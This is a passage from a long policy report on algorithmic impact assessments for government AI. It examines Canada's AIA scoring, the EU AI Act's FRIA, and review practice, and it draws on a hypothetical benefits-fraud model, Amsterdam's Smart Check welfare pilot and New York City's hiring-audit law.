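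The last point does not have to benefit claimants. In one published assessment, a department earned a point for preparing a case for the government's internal review board on IT architecture. A department can also get the deduction without consulting anyone, since it could still earn 67 of the 77 points, or 87%.

However, the deduction is sensibly capped at 15%, so a department cannot move a project from the highest risk level to the lowest by documenting mitigation measures. A project with a raw score of 105 would stay in Level III even with all 77 mitigation points, because its final score would be 53%. The all-or-nothing threshold for the deduction matters for projects that start just above a boundary between levels. A deduction that grew with each mitigation point would treat them more evenly.

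### Whether safeguards change the level

According to the Government of Canada, implementing the measures that the directive requires "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project", and only a new AIA with updated information can change the level. This seems to contradict the deduction, which is described on the same official page.

The two rules are compatible if the level stays fixed between assessments. Suppose the agency completes its first AIA during design, with 40 mitigation points, and the project is rated Level III. The agency then adds audit trails, an appeals process and better data checks. The project stays in Level III until the agency completes the questionnaire again, which it must do before launch. If the new safeguards bring the mitigation score to 62, the second AIA puts the project in Level II.

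Safeguards can lower the impact level, but only when the department answers the questions again. This gives a department with a high first score an incentive to adopt safeguards to qualify for a level with lighter duties. The published AIA should therefore show the raw score prominently alongside the final level, so that readers can see when the deduction lowered the level.

### What the points reward

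The data questions are worth 55 points and the impact questions 52. A project that received every impact point and no others would score 31%, which is Level II. A project that received every point except those for impact would score 69%, which is Level III.

Real projects rarely look like either extreme. A system with grave effects on people will usually also handle personal data and serve vulnerable clients, which adds points in other areas. Data problems can cause harm too. The officials who run the tool told Kaye that they set the points for a question by judging its significance relative to the others, and that using personal data, for example, raises the score. This is a reasonable way to start, but it relies on officials' judgement, and the weights alone don't show whether a Level III system does more harm than a Level II system.

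The weights can even give heavier duties to an agency that has removed most of the harm. Suppose a second agency uses the same fraud model but keeps paying people during the check, which cuts its impact points from 30 to 20 and gives it a raw score of 88. If it earns 61 mitigation points, its final score is 52% and it stays in Level III. The first agency still stops payments but has 62 mitigation points, so it is in Level II. The 10-point drop is invented, but the flaw is real, because the tool lowers the level when enough procedures are documented, without checking whether they address the worst effect.

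The Government of Canada makes a plainer mistake by telling departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no points for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. An agency that never found out how long suspensions last would choose the answer for the shortest impact and score lower than an agency that had found that families waited for weeks. The simple remedy is to give unknown risk answers the highest score until the department finds out.

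### A published Canadian assessment

A real form shows some of these problems. Canada's employment insurance programme has to recalculate benefits when new information arrives, which creates about 300,000 pieces of work a year. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that predicts whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change a person's benefit. The department would close the files where the model predicts no change and have officers concentrate on the rest.

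| | Fraud model (invented) | Employment insurance model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw impact score | 98 | 30 |
| Points from data | 32 | 18 |
| Points from impact | 30 | 9 |
| Mitigation score | 62 | 29 |
| Final level | II | I |

The raw scores are not strictly comparable, because the questionnaire has changed. An earlier version described by the Government of Canada had only 51 risk questions and 34 on mitigation. In the real score, the department got 12 of its 30 points for using personal information, drawing on several data sources and connecting to other IT systems. It got only five points for its ratings of the effects on rights, dignity, health, economic interests and the environment, because it chose "little to no impact" for all five.

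The rating for economic interests is the most doubtful. According to the department, the worst case is that the model marks a claim as unchanged when the person is entitled to a higher benefit. For someone out of work, the missing money could matter a good deal. The form gives no typical amount, so a reader cannot judge whether the rating of "little to no impact" is fair.

The department also reports that the model is 90% accurate at spotting claims where the benefit would stay the same. This could mean that 90% of the files it marks as unchanged really are unchanged, so one in ten people in that group would have the wrong benefit. Or it could mean that the model finds 90% of the unchanged files, which would leave the number of underpaid people unknown. Rating the impact required the first figure, with underpayments separated from overpayments.

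As safeguards, officers spot-check a random sample of the files marked as unchanged and recalculate a claim if the person inquires. The spot checks matter more, because people who don't know that their benefit is too low have little reason to inquire. The system could also help underpaid people by moving their files to the front of the queue. Level I may be the right result for this project, but the written explanations do not establish it. The department used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to justify its ratings on duration, rights and dignity.

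Two of the department's answers contradict each other. Under risk, it answered that the system would interface with other IT systems, which added four points. Under mitigation, it earned a point for answering that it would use the information in a closed system with no connection to any other. A reviewer could have caught this in a few minutes. Publication at least lets outsiders find such errors, which can't be seen from the score alone.

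### Can anyone add up rights?

Mantelero criticises the weights in Canada's scoring method and also argues that assessors should not combine effects on different rights at all. Mantelero and colleagues give the example of a system that has a low impact on data protection and a high impact on freedom of expression. Its overall impact is not medium, because the law considers each right separately and good data protection does not compensate people who cannot speak freely.

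Canada's total allows this kind of offsetting. Suppose two projects each score 36 points outside impact and data. One scores 45 for impact and 17 for data, and the other scores 15 and 47. Both total 98 and fall in Level III, although the first could seriously harm people while the second's problems are mostly poor data management.

Mantelero and colleagues allow a balancing test when two rights or interests conflict, but only after the assessor has rated each right separately. In their education case, about a university platform that predicts which students may drop out, they accept some effect on privacy because of the benefit to students' education. A reader can see both effects and dispute that choice, which would be much harder if the assessor had merged the ratings into one number.

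Defenders of scoring can reply that Canada's score only determines how much scrutiny a project gets, and that a department must obey the law whatever the level. A government with many systems cannot have a panel of human rights lawyers review each one. A public formula also makes it harder for managers to argue for lighter duties, because they would have to give a false answer that others can read instead of just declaring the project harmless. A rough score that sends most of the dangerous systems to closer review could do more good than a careful method that few departments have the staff to use.

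This reply holds as long as people use the score only for sorting, but not when a manager presents Level II as proof that the effects are acceptable. Kaye warns that people can misinterpret the scores such tools produce, and official labels such as "moderate impact" make this mistake easy. A more careful rating can be misused too. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights call the temptation to reduce a FRIA to a simple checklist "inherently dangerous".

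The objection also applies in part to Mantelero's own model. The model never offsets one right against another, but within a single right it combines probability with exposure, so a harm that is certain to happen can be rated lower because it has few victims. For example, the loss of a home could be rated lower because few families are affected, even though the loss is just as serious for each of them.

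Canada could keep its formula and remove the worst of the offsetting by placing any project rated "very high" for any effect on people in at least Level III, whatever its total. The department could still add up points to sort the remaining projects. The new rule would send some harmless systems to closer review, which takes officials' time, but the people affected bear the consequences of the present formula's mistakes.

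### Limits that no score can override

Some uses should never be rated, because they are prohibited no matter how low the rating would be or how many mitigations are in place. The EU AI Act bans certain practices outright, including some forms of social scoring, and Mantelero accepts that no impact assessment can make a prohibited use permissible.

The law can also make a risk to rights acceptable. If it requires a feature that creates such a risk, Mantelero and colleagues accept the risk to the extent that the system meets the requirement. The benefits agency should be careful with this exception, because a law may require it to check claims for fraud without requiring it to stop payments first. Only the fraud checks would then qualify.

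The ISO/IEC standard leaves such limits to the organisation, which can define "restricted" uses in advance. Canada's formula has no equivalent, because no single answer about the effects on people determines the impact level by itself. The government's lawyers may still object to a project.

An agency that sets its own limits should choose things it controls. For example, it can guarantee that it will never stop a payment before an officer has read the file, and an auditor can check this from the payment records. Preventing every eviction is beyond its control, because evictions also depend on landlords, claimants' savings and luck.

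## From findings to a decision, publication and review

Once the benefits agency has rated the harms, it has to choose a mitigation for each one, put someone in charge of it and decide how to check that it works. For the newer version of the fraud model, part of the plan might look like this:

| Harm | Mitigation | Owner | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants lose their rent money during a check | Keep paying until an officer has read the file | Head of payments | Number of payments stopped before anyone opened the file |
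| People who fill in the form in a second language misread the rent question, so the model flags them more often | Rewrite and translate the question | Head of the forms team | False alarm rate by language, on new claims |
| Officers treat a high score as proof | Hide the score until the officer has recorded a view | Head of fraud checks | Officers' decisions on test files with known answers |
| Few wrongly suspended people appeal | Print a staffed phone number on the letter | Head of appeals | Share of calls answered; share of wrongly suspended people who appeal |

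The owner of each mitigation needs the authority and budget to carry it out. The checks should measure what happens to claimants, because a record that someone translated the form doesn't show that claimants understood it.

Mitigations also have costs, which the plan should include. If officers open each file after a week, continuing to pay in the meantime spares honest claimants 4,900 weeks without benefits. It also pays about 1,600 weeks of benefits to people committing fraud, and the agency may never recover some of that money.

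### Judging the risk that remains

Suppose the agency keeps paying until an officer has read the file, and the officers then wrongly stop payment on 4% of the 4,900 honest claims that the model flags. That leaves 196 wrongful suspensions. If one in 50 leads to an eviction, the expected number of evictions falls from 98 to about four.

Whether four evictions are acceptable depends partly on what the agency would do without the model. If it would check 6,500 claims picked at random, officers making mistakes at the same rate would wrongly suspect about 255 people and cause about five evictions, while finding far fewer frauds, so the model is clearly better. But if the agency would check only 1,000 random claims, it could expect less than one eviction, though it would find only 20 frauds. The assessment should therefore record which alternatives the agency considered.

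The rules offer little help with this judgement. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level, but it does not define "acceptable". Article 27, which governs the deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), does not mention residual risk. Version 1.0 of NIST's framework calls for organisations to document the residual risks to those who acquire or use a system, but this does not cover a claimant, who does neither.

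### Who can approve, refuse or stop the system

A manager who has promised savings from the model has a reason to find the residual risk acceptable, so someone more senior or outside the programme should make the decision. That person may approve the system, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as a three-month trial in one office. The agency should also name someone who can switch the model off at short notice, and make sure officers can process claims without it.

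In Canada, a system's impact level determines who approves it and sets several other duties. The table lists the main ones from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the proposal that preceded the June 2025 amendments, so the final wording may differ in places.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
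| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | The system may decide alone; staff check its quality and can override it | The system may decide alone; staff check its quality and can override it | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision |
| Explanation | A public account of how the system works | The public account, plus specific reasons for anyone refused a benefit or service | The public account, plus specific reasons for anyone refused a benefit or service | The public account, plus specific reasons for anyone refused a benefit or service |
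| Approval | Assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme | Assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme | Deputy head, the department's most senior official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

These differences make the scoring threshold for mitigation important. A single mitigation point moved the earlier version of the fraud model from Level III to Level II, which removed the requirements that a person make the final decision and that the deputy head approve the system.

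The duties also depend on what the department counts as a decision. If it treats a suspension as only a step towards the final decision, it might let the model stop payments by itself even at Level III, and might argue that it owes no specific reasons because it has not yet refused anyone a benefit. But a suspension can leave a family without rent money, so the department should apply both duties to it.

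Requiring a person to decide does not guarantee a real review. An officer who has to clear 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. A checklist from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) stresses that how well human oversight works depends on how organisations design it and carry it out. It recommends more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high.

Peer reviewers have even less power than officers. According to guidance from the Government of Canada (2025), the department selects them, and they may come from universities, other governments, non-governmental organisations or contractors. The department must publish their review, or a summary, before launch, but the directive does not oblige it to follow their advice. The proposal would strengthen peer review. Experts would examine the impact assessment as well as the system, and a department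 could no longer avoid consulting them by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

A claimant cannot enforce the directive either. Mabkhout (2026) explains in *Directive* that this kind of instrument guides officials but gives outsiders no rights, and that a breach leads to administrative rather than judicial consequences. A claimant can still challenge the decision in their own case, and courts can intervene if it was, for example, discriminatory or unreasonable.

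### What an EU authority can do

An EU market surveillance authority receives the FRIA template but does not have to approve it, so its powers to intervene come from other articles. Under Article 79, it must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. If it finds the system breaks the Act's rules, it can order the provider or deployer to correct the problem, or have the system taken off the market. Article 82 also lets it demand measures for a system that complies with the Act but still presents such a risk.

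A frank FRIA could prompt the authority to investigate, which gives deployers a reason to write a vague one. The authority could reduce this incentive by treating a FRIA that reports a serious risk and a credible plan to mitigate it more favourably than one that reports no risks.

The Canadian and EU review processes have different weaknesses. Canadian ministers must approve a Level IV system before launch, but they belong to the same government as the department that wants to use it. The EU authority is separate from the benefits agency, but it might not examine the system until after families have lost their payments.

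Article 26 also places a duty on deployers. If the agency has reason to think that using the model as instructed presents such a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority.

### How the assessment fits into wider controls

An impact assessment has more effect if the organisation connects it to the procedures it already uses to run its systems. ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable standard for managing AI, requires this connection. The organisation must consider the results of its impact assessments when it assesses risks, and designated managers must approve the plan for treating those risks and accept any that remain. Internal auditors then check whether staff follow the procedures, and senior managers periodically review how well the procedures work.

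An outside certifier can refuse to certify an agency that skips its impact assessments. But the certificate covers the agency's management system, so an agency could be certified while using a model whose harms it assessed properly but accepted too readily.

NIST's voluntary framework divides the work into four functions. The organisation sets policies and assigns responsibility under "govern". Most of the impact assessment belongs under "map", which covers the system's setting and its likely effects on people. "Measure" covers tests and other evidence. "Manage" includes choosing mitigations, deciding whether to go ahead, and keeping a way to switch the system off.

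Conformity assessment is less closely connected to the agency's findings because it evaluates the product. For a public benefits system, the provider does the assessment itself before the system goes on the market, so the system can pass before the agency has decided whether to suspend anyone's payment.

An outside auditor may find problems that these procedures have missed, but needs access to the system. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the directive requires the government to keep the right to test proprietary systems, and to authorise outsiders to test them, for purposes such as an audit or a court case. A benefits agency elsewhere would have to write a similar right into its contract with the supplier.

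| Control | Role of the impact assessment | Power to overrule the agency's decision |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Feeds into risk assessment and management review | Senior managers can stop the system; a certifier can only withhold or withdraw the certificate |
| NIST framework | Informs the organisation's own decision | None, beyond the powers that the organisation gives its staff |
| Conformity assessment | None; the provider checks the product separately | A failed check keeps the system off the EU market; a pass does not oblige the agency to use it |
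| Canadian peer review | Experts may examine it alongside the system | None |
| Outside audit | Serves as evidence | Only what a law or contract provides |
| EU market surveillance authority | Receives the completed template | Can order corrections or have the system withdrawn |
| Court | May serve as evidence in a case | Can overturn an unlawful decision |

### Publication and confidentiality

Canadian departments must publish the final version of their Algorithmic Impact Assessment on the government's open data portal, in English and French. The EU AI Act does not require deployers to publish the whole fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), but public bodies must register their use of a high-risk system in the EU database and include a summary of the FRIA's findings. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see.

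Publication lets people challenge an assessment before they have suffered the harm it describes. An advice charity whose clients wait five weeks might recognise that the agency's claim of "brief delays" is wrong. Mabkhout quotes the American legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, who called openness "the natural enemy of arbitrariness". Davis was writing about officials' discretion in general, but the argument applies well to a fraud score that claimants cannot see.

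Outsiders can also look for missing assessments. Canada's federal AI register covers more than 400 systems at 42 institutions, according to Mabkhout. Many of these systems may not need an AIA, since the register includes systems still under study and the directive covers only those involved in administrative decisions. But a journalist can now ask a department why a particular system has no AIA.

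There are also good reasons to withhold some details. Publishing them could help fraudsters, and a small table of results might identify a claimant with a rare illness. A benefits agency could follow the Government of Canada's advice on national security systems and leave out only what would cause harm.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason for secrecy. *France*, an article by the law firm Rödl, describes a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on 27 February 2025 about a conflict between trade secrets and people's right to information about automated decisions. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the two interests. The case concerned explanations for individuals, but an agency could treat its assessment the same way by publishing the findings and giving the protected details only to the authority.

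Publication may also make officials less candid. Someone who expects to see the assessment in a newspaper may write "some inconvenience" instead of "eviction". Keeping early drafts private would help, as long as the final version includes figures that outsiders can check, such as the number of wrongful suspensions and how long they lasted.

Publishing a system's source code matters less to most claimants than a clear account of who faces false alarms and whom to call, because few of them could use the code. Canada's 2023 directive required departments to release source code that the government owned, with some exceptions, and the 2024 proposal dropped this requirement.

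### A one-page card compared with a full report

A published assessment may be too long or technical for the people it concerns. Bogucka and colleagues designed a one-page card that gives an AI system's purpose and legal risk level, its benefits, its risks and mitigations, its data and models, and where to report a problem. A code on the card links to the full report. They tested the card online with 235 people in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who roughly matched the population by age, sex and race.

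Each participant used the card for one system and a full report for another. The two hypothetical systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises customers' faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. The report covered the card's topics in more detail. After reading each document, the participant wrote an email of 50 to 250 words. Developers and compliance experts advised an ethics committee for or against the system. Members of the public wrote to the organisation using the system, either to thank it or to ask it to remove the system.

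| | Developers: report | Developers: card | Compliance experts: report | Compliance experts: card | Public: report | Public: card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email quality (1–5) | 2.17 | 3.53 | 2.31 | 3.59 | 1.91 | 2.92 |
| Time taken (min:sec) | 7:40 | 6:05 | 9:55 | 7:24 | 6:34 | 5:26 |
| Usability (0–100) | 59 | 67 | 58 | 69 | 49 | 63 |

All three groups wrote better emails in less time with the card. It was also the favourite of 58% of developers, 58% of compliance experts and 70% of the public.

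The difference in quality is large, but the scoring may have favoured the card. Two researchers rated the emails without knowing which document each writer had used. They gave the highest marks to emails that made a clear recommendation and drew on several kinds of argument, such as risks, benefits, data and mitigations. The card lays out those subjects on one page, which makes such an email easier to write. The scores do not measure how well people understood the system or how sound their decisions were. Some participants also found the card too simple for a complex choice.

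The experiment therefore supports using a card as an introduction. Bogucka and colleagues do not regard it as a replacement for the report, especially where an organisation must prove that it complies with the law. They also drew up a card for a system that helps allocate housing benefit, but did not test that card. They cite earlier research which found that people who struggle with numbers understand frequencies better than percentages. A card for the fraud model could give the error rate as five wrongly flagged claims in every 100 honest ones, and ten in every 100 honest ones from people who fill in the form in a second language.

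### When to assess again

Because staff cuts or a longer queue can make an assessment out of date as easily as a new model can, the agency should set triggers for its procedures as well as its software:

| Event | What to examine again |
|---|---|
| The provider retrains or updates the model | False alarm rates for each group, on the agency's own claims |
| The agency lowers the score at which it flags a claim | Number of honest people flagged, and the officers' workload |
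| Another department wants the scores | The whole assessment, because the purpose and the people affected may differ |
| The queue exceeds two weeks | Length of suspensions, missed rent and evictions |
| A claimant suffers serious harm after a suspension | The cause, similar cases, and whether to stop using the model |
| The benefit rules or the economy change | Whether the old test results still apply |

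The agency needs a separate review limit for each group it is worried about, because an average can hide a change that should trigger a review. The newer model wrongly flags 10% of honest second-language claims and 5% of honest claims overall. If the agency reviewed the model only when the overall rate reached 6%, the second-language rate could rise to 15% before a review began, adding 980 wrongful flags.

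Regular reviews can catch problems that nobody thought to list as triggers for a review. The Government of Canada suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people, operate in fast-changing conditions or have an impact level of III or IV. Its 2024 proposal would also have departments record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff override the system, and use these records to correct problems. If officers never override a fraud score, the model may be very accurate, or the officers may have stopped reading the files. A reviewer could check by giving them a few files in which the score is plainly wrong.

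### Checking whether the promised benefits arrived

Reviews tend to concentrate on harms, but a system that harms few people may still not be worth using if it achieves little. In *Impact Matters!*, Züger, State and Winter (2026) propose the Impact-AI method for examining the benefits that AI projects claim. They developed it with Greenpeace and ECOnGOOD, an organisation that audits companies' contribution to the public interest. Outside auditors apply the method to projects already in use, mainly those that say they serve the public interest or sustainability.

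The auditors first study public sources, request internal documents and talk to independent experts. They then conduct four interviews, two with the project lead and two with the technical lead. The interviews cover how the project makes decisions, its social, environmental and economic effects, how the model and data work, and the sustainability of the technology itself. There are 218 questions, some of which the auditors adapt to the project. Finally, they rate the answers against 32 criteria on a five-step scale from green to red.

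The auditors would examine the project's "theory of change", its account of how the system should produce the intended benefit. For the fraud model, a high score should lead an officer to a fraudulent claim sooner, and the agency should then stop paying it or recover the money. Each step could fail. The model might flag frauds that officers cannot prove, or the checks might cost more than they save. The auditors would also ask why the agency used AI at all, and might find that a clearer form would have prevented many of the overpayments.

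The method has some weaknesses as a test of benefits. Its main evidence comes from people who work on the project and have reason to present it well, and the auditors interview users or affected people only when they consider it necessary. The auditors also need the project's consent, so the projects with the most to hide can refuse. Züger and colleagues had completed two audits when they submitted the paper and planned to apply the method to 15 projects. They hope to add experiments on models and data where they can get access. To audit the fraud model, they would also need the agency's payment records and interviews with suspended claimants, because the agency's managers may know how much fraud they found without knowing how many honest claimants were unable to pay their rent.

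## What is known about whether assessments work

An impact assessment works if it changes what happens to people. In the benefits case, the assessment's findings might lead the agency to keep paying claimants during checks, delay the launch or drop the model, so that fewer families miss their rent. An assessment could also help after the launch if a claimant's lawyer used the published version to get a wrongly stopped payment restored. Completing and publishing a form achieves none of this by itself, but forms are much easier to count than prevented evictions.

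No published study appears to have compared systems that had an impact assessment with similar systems that had none, and measured outcomes for the people affected. Most of the evidence is therefore about the assessment forms. The best available evidence comes from Canada's published assessments, a welfare experiment in Amsterdam that journalists examined closely, and New York City's law on hiring software.

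### Canada's published assessments

Canada has required Algorithmic Impact Assessments (AIAs) for longer than almost anyone, but departments have published few of them. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported only one early on, submitted by the Treasury Board itself. The officials Bitar, Hall and Deshaies later counted five in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* then reported 18. By August 2024 there were 22, and Kaye found that nearly half concerned systems at the immigration department.

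It is hard to tell how many AIAs are missing. Canada's federal AI register is only a rough guide, because many of the systems on it may not need an AIA. The OECD also notes that officials compiled the register from existing sources, including AIAs, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. A system that nobody has assessed or asked about could therefore be absent from both the register and the list of AIAs.

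Bitar and colleagues' review is a consultation draft that gives their team's view, not the government's. They point out that the directive exempted older systems and that many departments were moving staff to the pandemic response. But they think many departments may not have known about the directive or which systems it covered. If so, some required assessments were never done. The Treasury Board Secretariat had not disciplined anyone, although breaking its rules can lead to anything from extra training to financial penalties.

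It was also hard to tell whether departments had published late, because the directive did not make clear when they had to publish. Bitar and colleagues recommended requiring publication before a system goes into production, adding a question about why a department was automating a decision, and extending the directive to systems used on the government's own employees. All three changes are now in force. The reviews have therefore improved the rules, but this does not show whether the rules have improved decisions about clients.

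Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials who oversee the tool, told Kaye that the assessments had improved over five years, especially where departments chose to work with his team. He is well placed to know, but he is judging his own programme. The employment insurance form, which repeats a paragraph and contains contradictory answers, suggests that there was much to improve.

The clearest sign of a practical effect comes from immigration lawyers. Will Tao, a lawyer in British Columbia, told Kaye about an assessment of a tool that sorts work permit applications from young people. The department published it with an extra analysis of the tool's effects by gender and age. Lawyers had asked for such documents before with little success, and this one helped them discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how applicants are categorised. Lawyers who know this can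 prepare better applications or ask more precise questions in court, but Kaye gives no example of a decision being overturned as a result.

Researchers can't easily find out whether the AIA changes designs, because departments complete it twice but only have to publish the final version. If the benefits agency's first version planned to suspend payments at once and its second planned to wait for an officer, a reader with both versions could ask what led to the change. Publishing both would take almost no extra work. Departments must review and update their published AIAs on a schedule, so keeping old versions online would let outsiders follow changes after launch.

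### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

Amsterdam built a system much like the benefits agency's and took far more care over it than most governments do. The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

When someone applied for welfare in the city, a caseworker read the application and sent it to investigators if something looked wrong. Investigators could demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, and payments could be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first screening, so that it could investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It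 projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, but not on gender, nationality, age or postal code. The city also chose a type of model whose workings people can follow.

*Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, lists a data protection impact assessment, a human rights and algorithms impact assessment, an AI impact assessment and an information security scan. Staff received training and written instructions so that they would not trust the model too much. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

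The Participation Council, a standing panel of 15 members that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, objected to the project itself. City staff first presented the plan to the panel in autumn 2021, and after its comments the city reduced the number of variables and removed age. The panel still objected after two more meetings. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead with the pilot, and members of the elected city council learned of it only in the month when it was due to begin.

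#### The bias tests

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on real applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators checked the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western nationality. The model also wrongly flagged men more often than women.

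Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers for bias. They showed the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

"Wrongly flagged" can mean several things, and the choice matters. The figures for the first model show how much:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
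| Share wrongly flagged among applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the first three measures, the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse. On the last, a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. When the true rate of problems differs between two groups, a model generally cannot equalise all these measures at once. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

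To correct the bias, the data scientists changed the weight of past cases in training. For people with a non-Western nationality, they gave less weight to cases that had deserved investigation and more to cases that had not. They did the reverse for people with a Western nationality. This removed most of the gap between nationalities, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that needed a closer look. But the correction widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else. The city had not checked the model's results for applicants with children. Lighthouse Reports found the problem later by sending the city tests to run on the city's data.

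#### The trial and the decision to stop

In mid-2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The number of investigations rose instead of falling, and the share that turned up something worth investigating barely changed. Bias also returned, in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others.

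The two accounts differ on whether the model could be compared directly with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed every application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could not compare the two directly. The register entry fits the Lighthouse Reports account better, since it describes enforcement staff checking the applications the model had flagged. If that account is right, the finding that the model did no better than caseworkers relies on the caseworkers' record from other periods.

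The reversal of the bias may also be partly due to chance. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The increase in investigations is easier to explain. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so the model's risk estimates were probably far too high. Raising the cut-off score could have fixed that.

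The project team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said the bias would have been very difficult to justify. The city estimated the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Amsterdam's evaluation as a whole succeeded, because the city found that its system did not work and dropped it before it reached most of the city's welfare applicants. The written assessments contributed little to this success, since they had cleared the project for launch. The city stopped because it had decided in advance to measure bias and performance on live cases, and because an elected government would have had to defend the results. For an agency with a limited budget, this is a strong argument for spending more on a small trial and less on further documents.

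The claimants' panel had reached the right practical conclusion 20 months earlier, at far less expense. Its members could not have known which groups the model would wrongly flag, and they might have opposed a model that worked. But their argument about proportionality did not depend on the error rates. No document that the city has described explains why it went ahead despite that argument. The city owed the panel at least a written answer.

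An assessment that covers only the new system can leave people with an old one that is just as bad. When the city stopped the pilot, applications went back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias in the human process but has postponed it several times.

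Other governments learned of their problems from outsiders. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that Sweden's social insurance agency stopped using a fraud model only after journalists and the data protection authority had investigated it. Amsterdam's approach compares well with these because the city found the bias during a short trial. But a city that volunteers for so much testing probably differs from the others in many ways, and it may do assessments because it was already cautious.

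### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires a bias audit, which is narrower than an impact assessment. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law is useful evidence about impact assessments because, like many assessment rules, it relies on organisations to recognise that they are covered and to disclose the results themselves.

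The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Under a long-standing US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. But the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

Very few employers publish audit reports or notices to candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. New York City kept no public collection of audits, some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before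 the researchers had finished checking it.

Employers with missing audits may not have broken the law, because it applies only if an employer relies entirely on a tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that decides its tool falls outside this definition publishes nothing, so outsiders cannot distinguish it from one that ignored the law. The title *Null Compliance* refers to this uncertainty. The EU AI Act has a similar weakness, but a provider that declares its system not to be high-risk must still register it.

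The existing audits may give too favorable a picture. Across 13 reports in the earlier study, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8, according to Gerchick and colleagues. But employers with bad results have an obvious reason to decide that the law does not cover them, and many audits leave out applicants whose sex or race the employer does not know. The example above could also have included 50 applicants of unknown sex, of whom the tool selected ten. If all 50 were women, the tool selected 50 of 150 women, and the true ratio is 0.67 instead of 0.8.

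Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

#### What the state comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law in the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the review. The city department responsible for enforcement had checked 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

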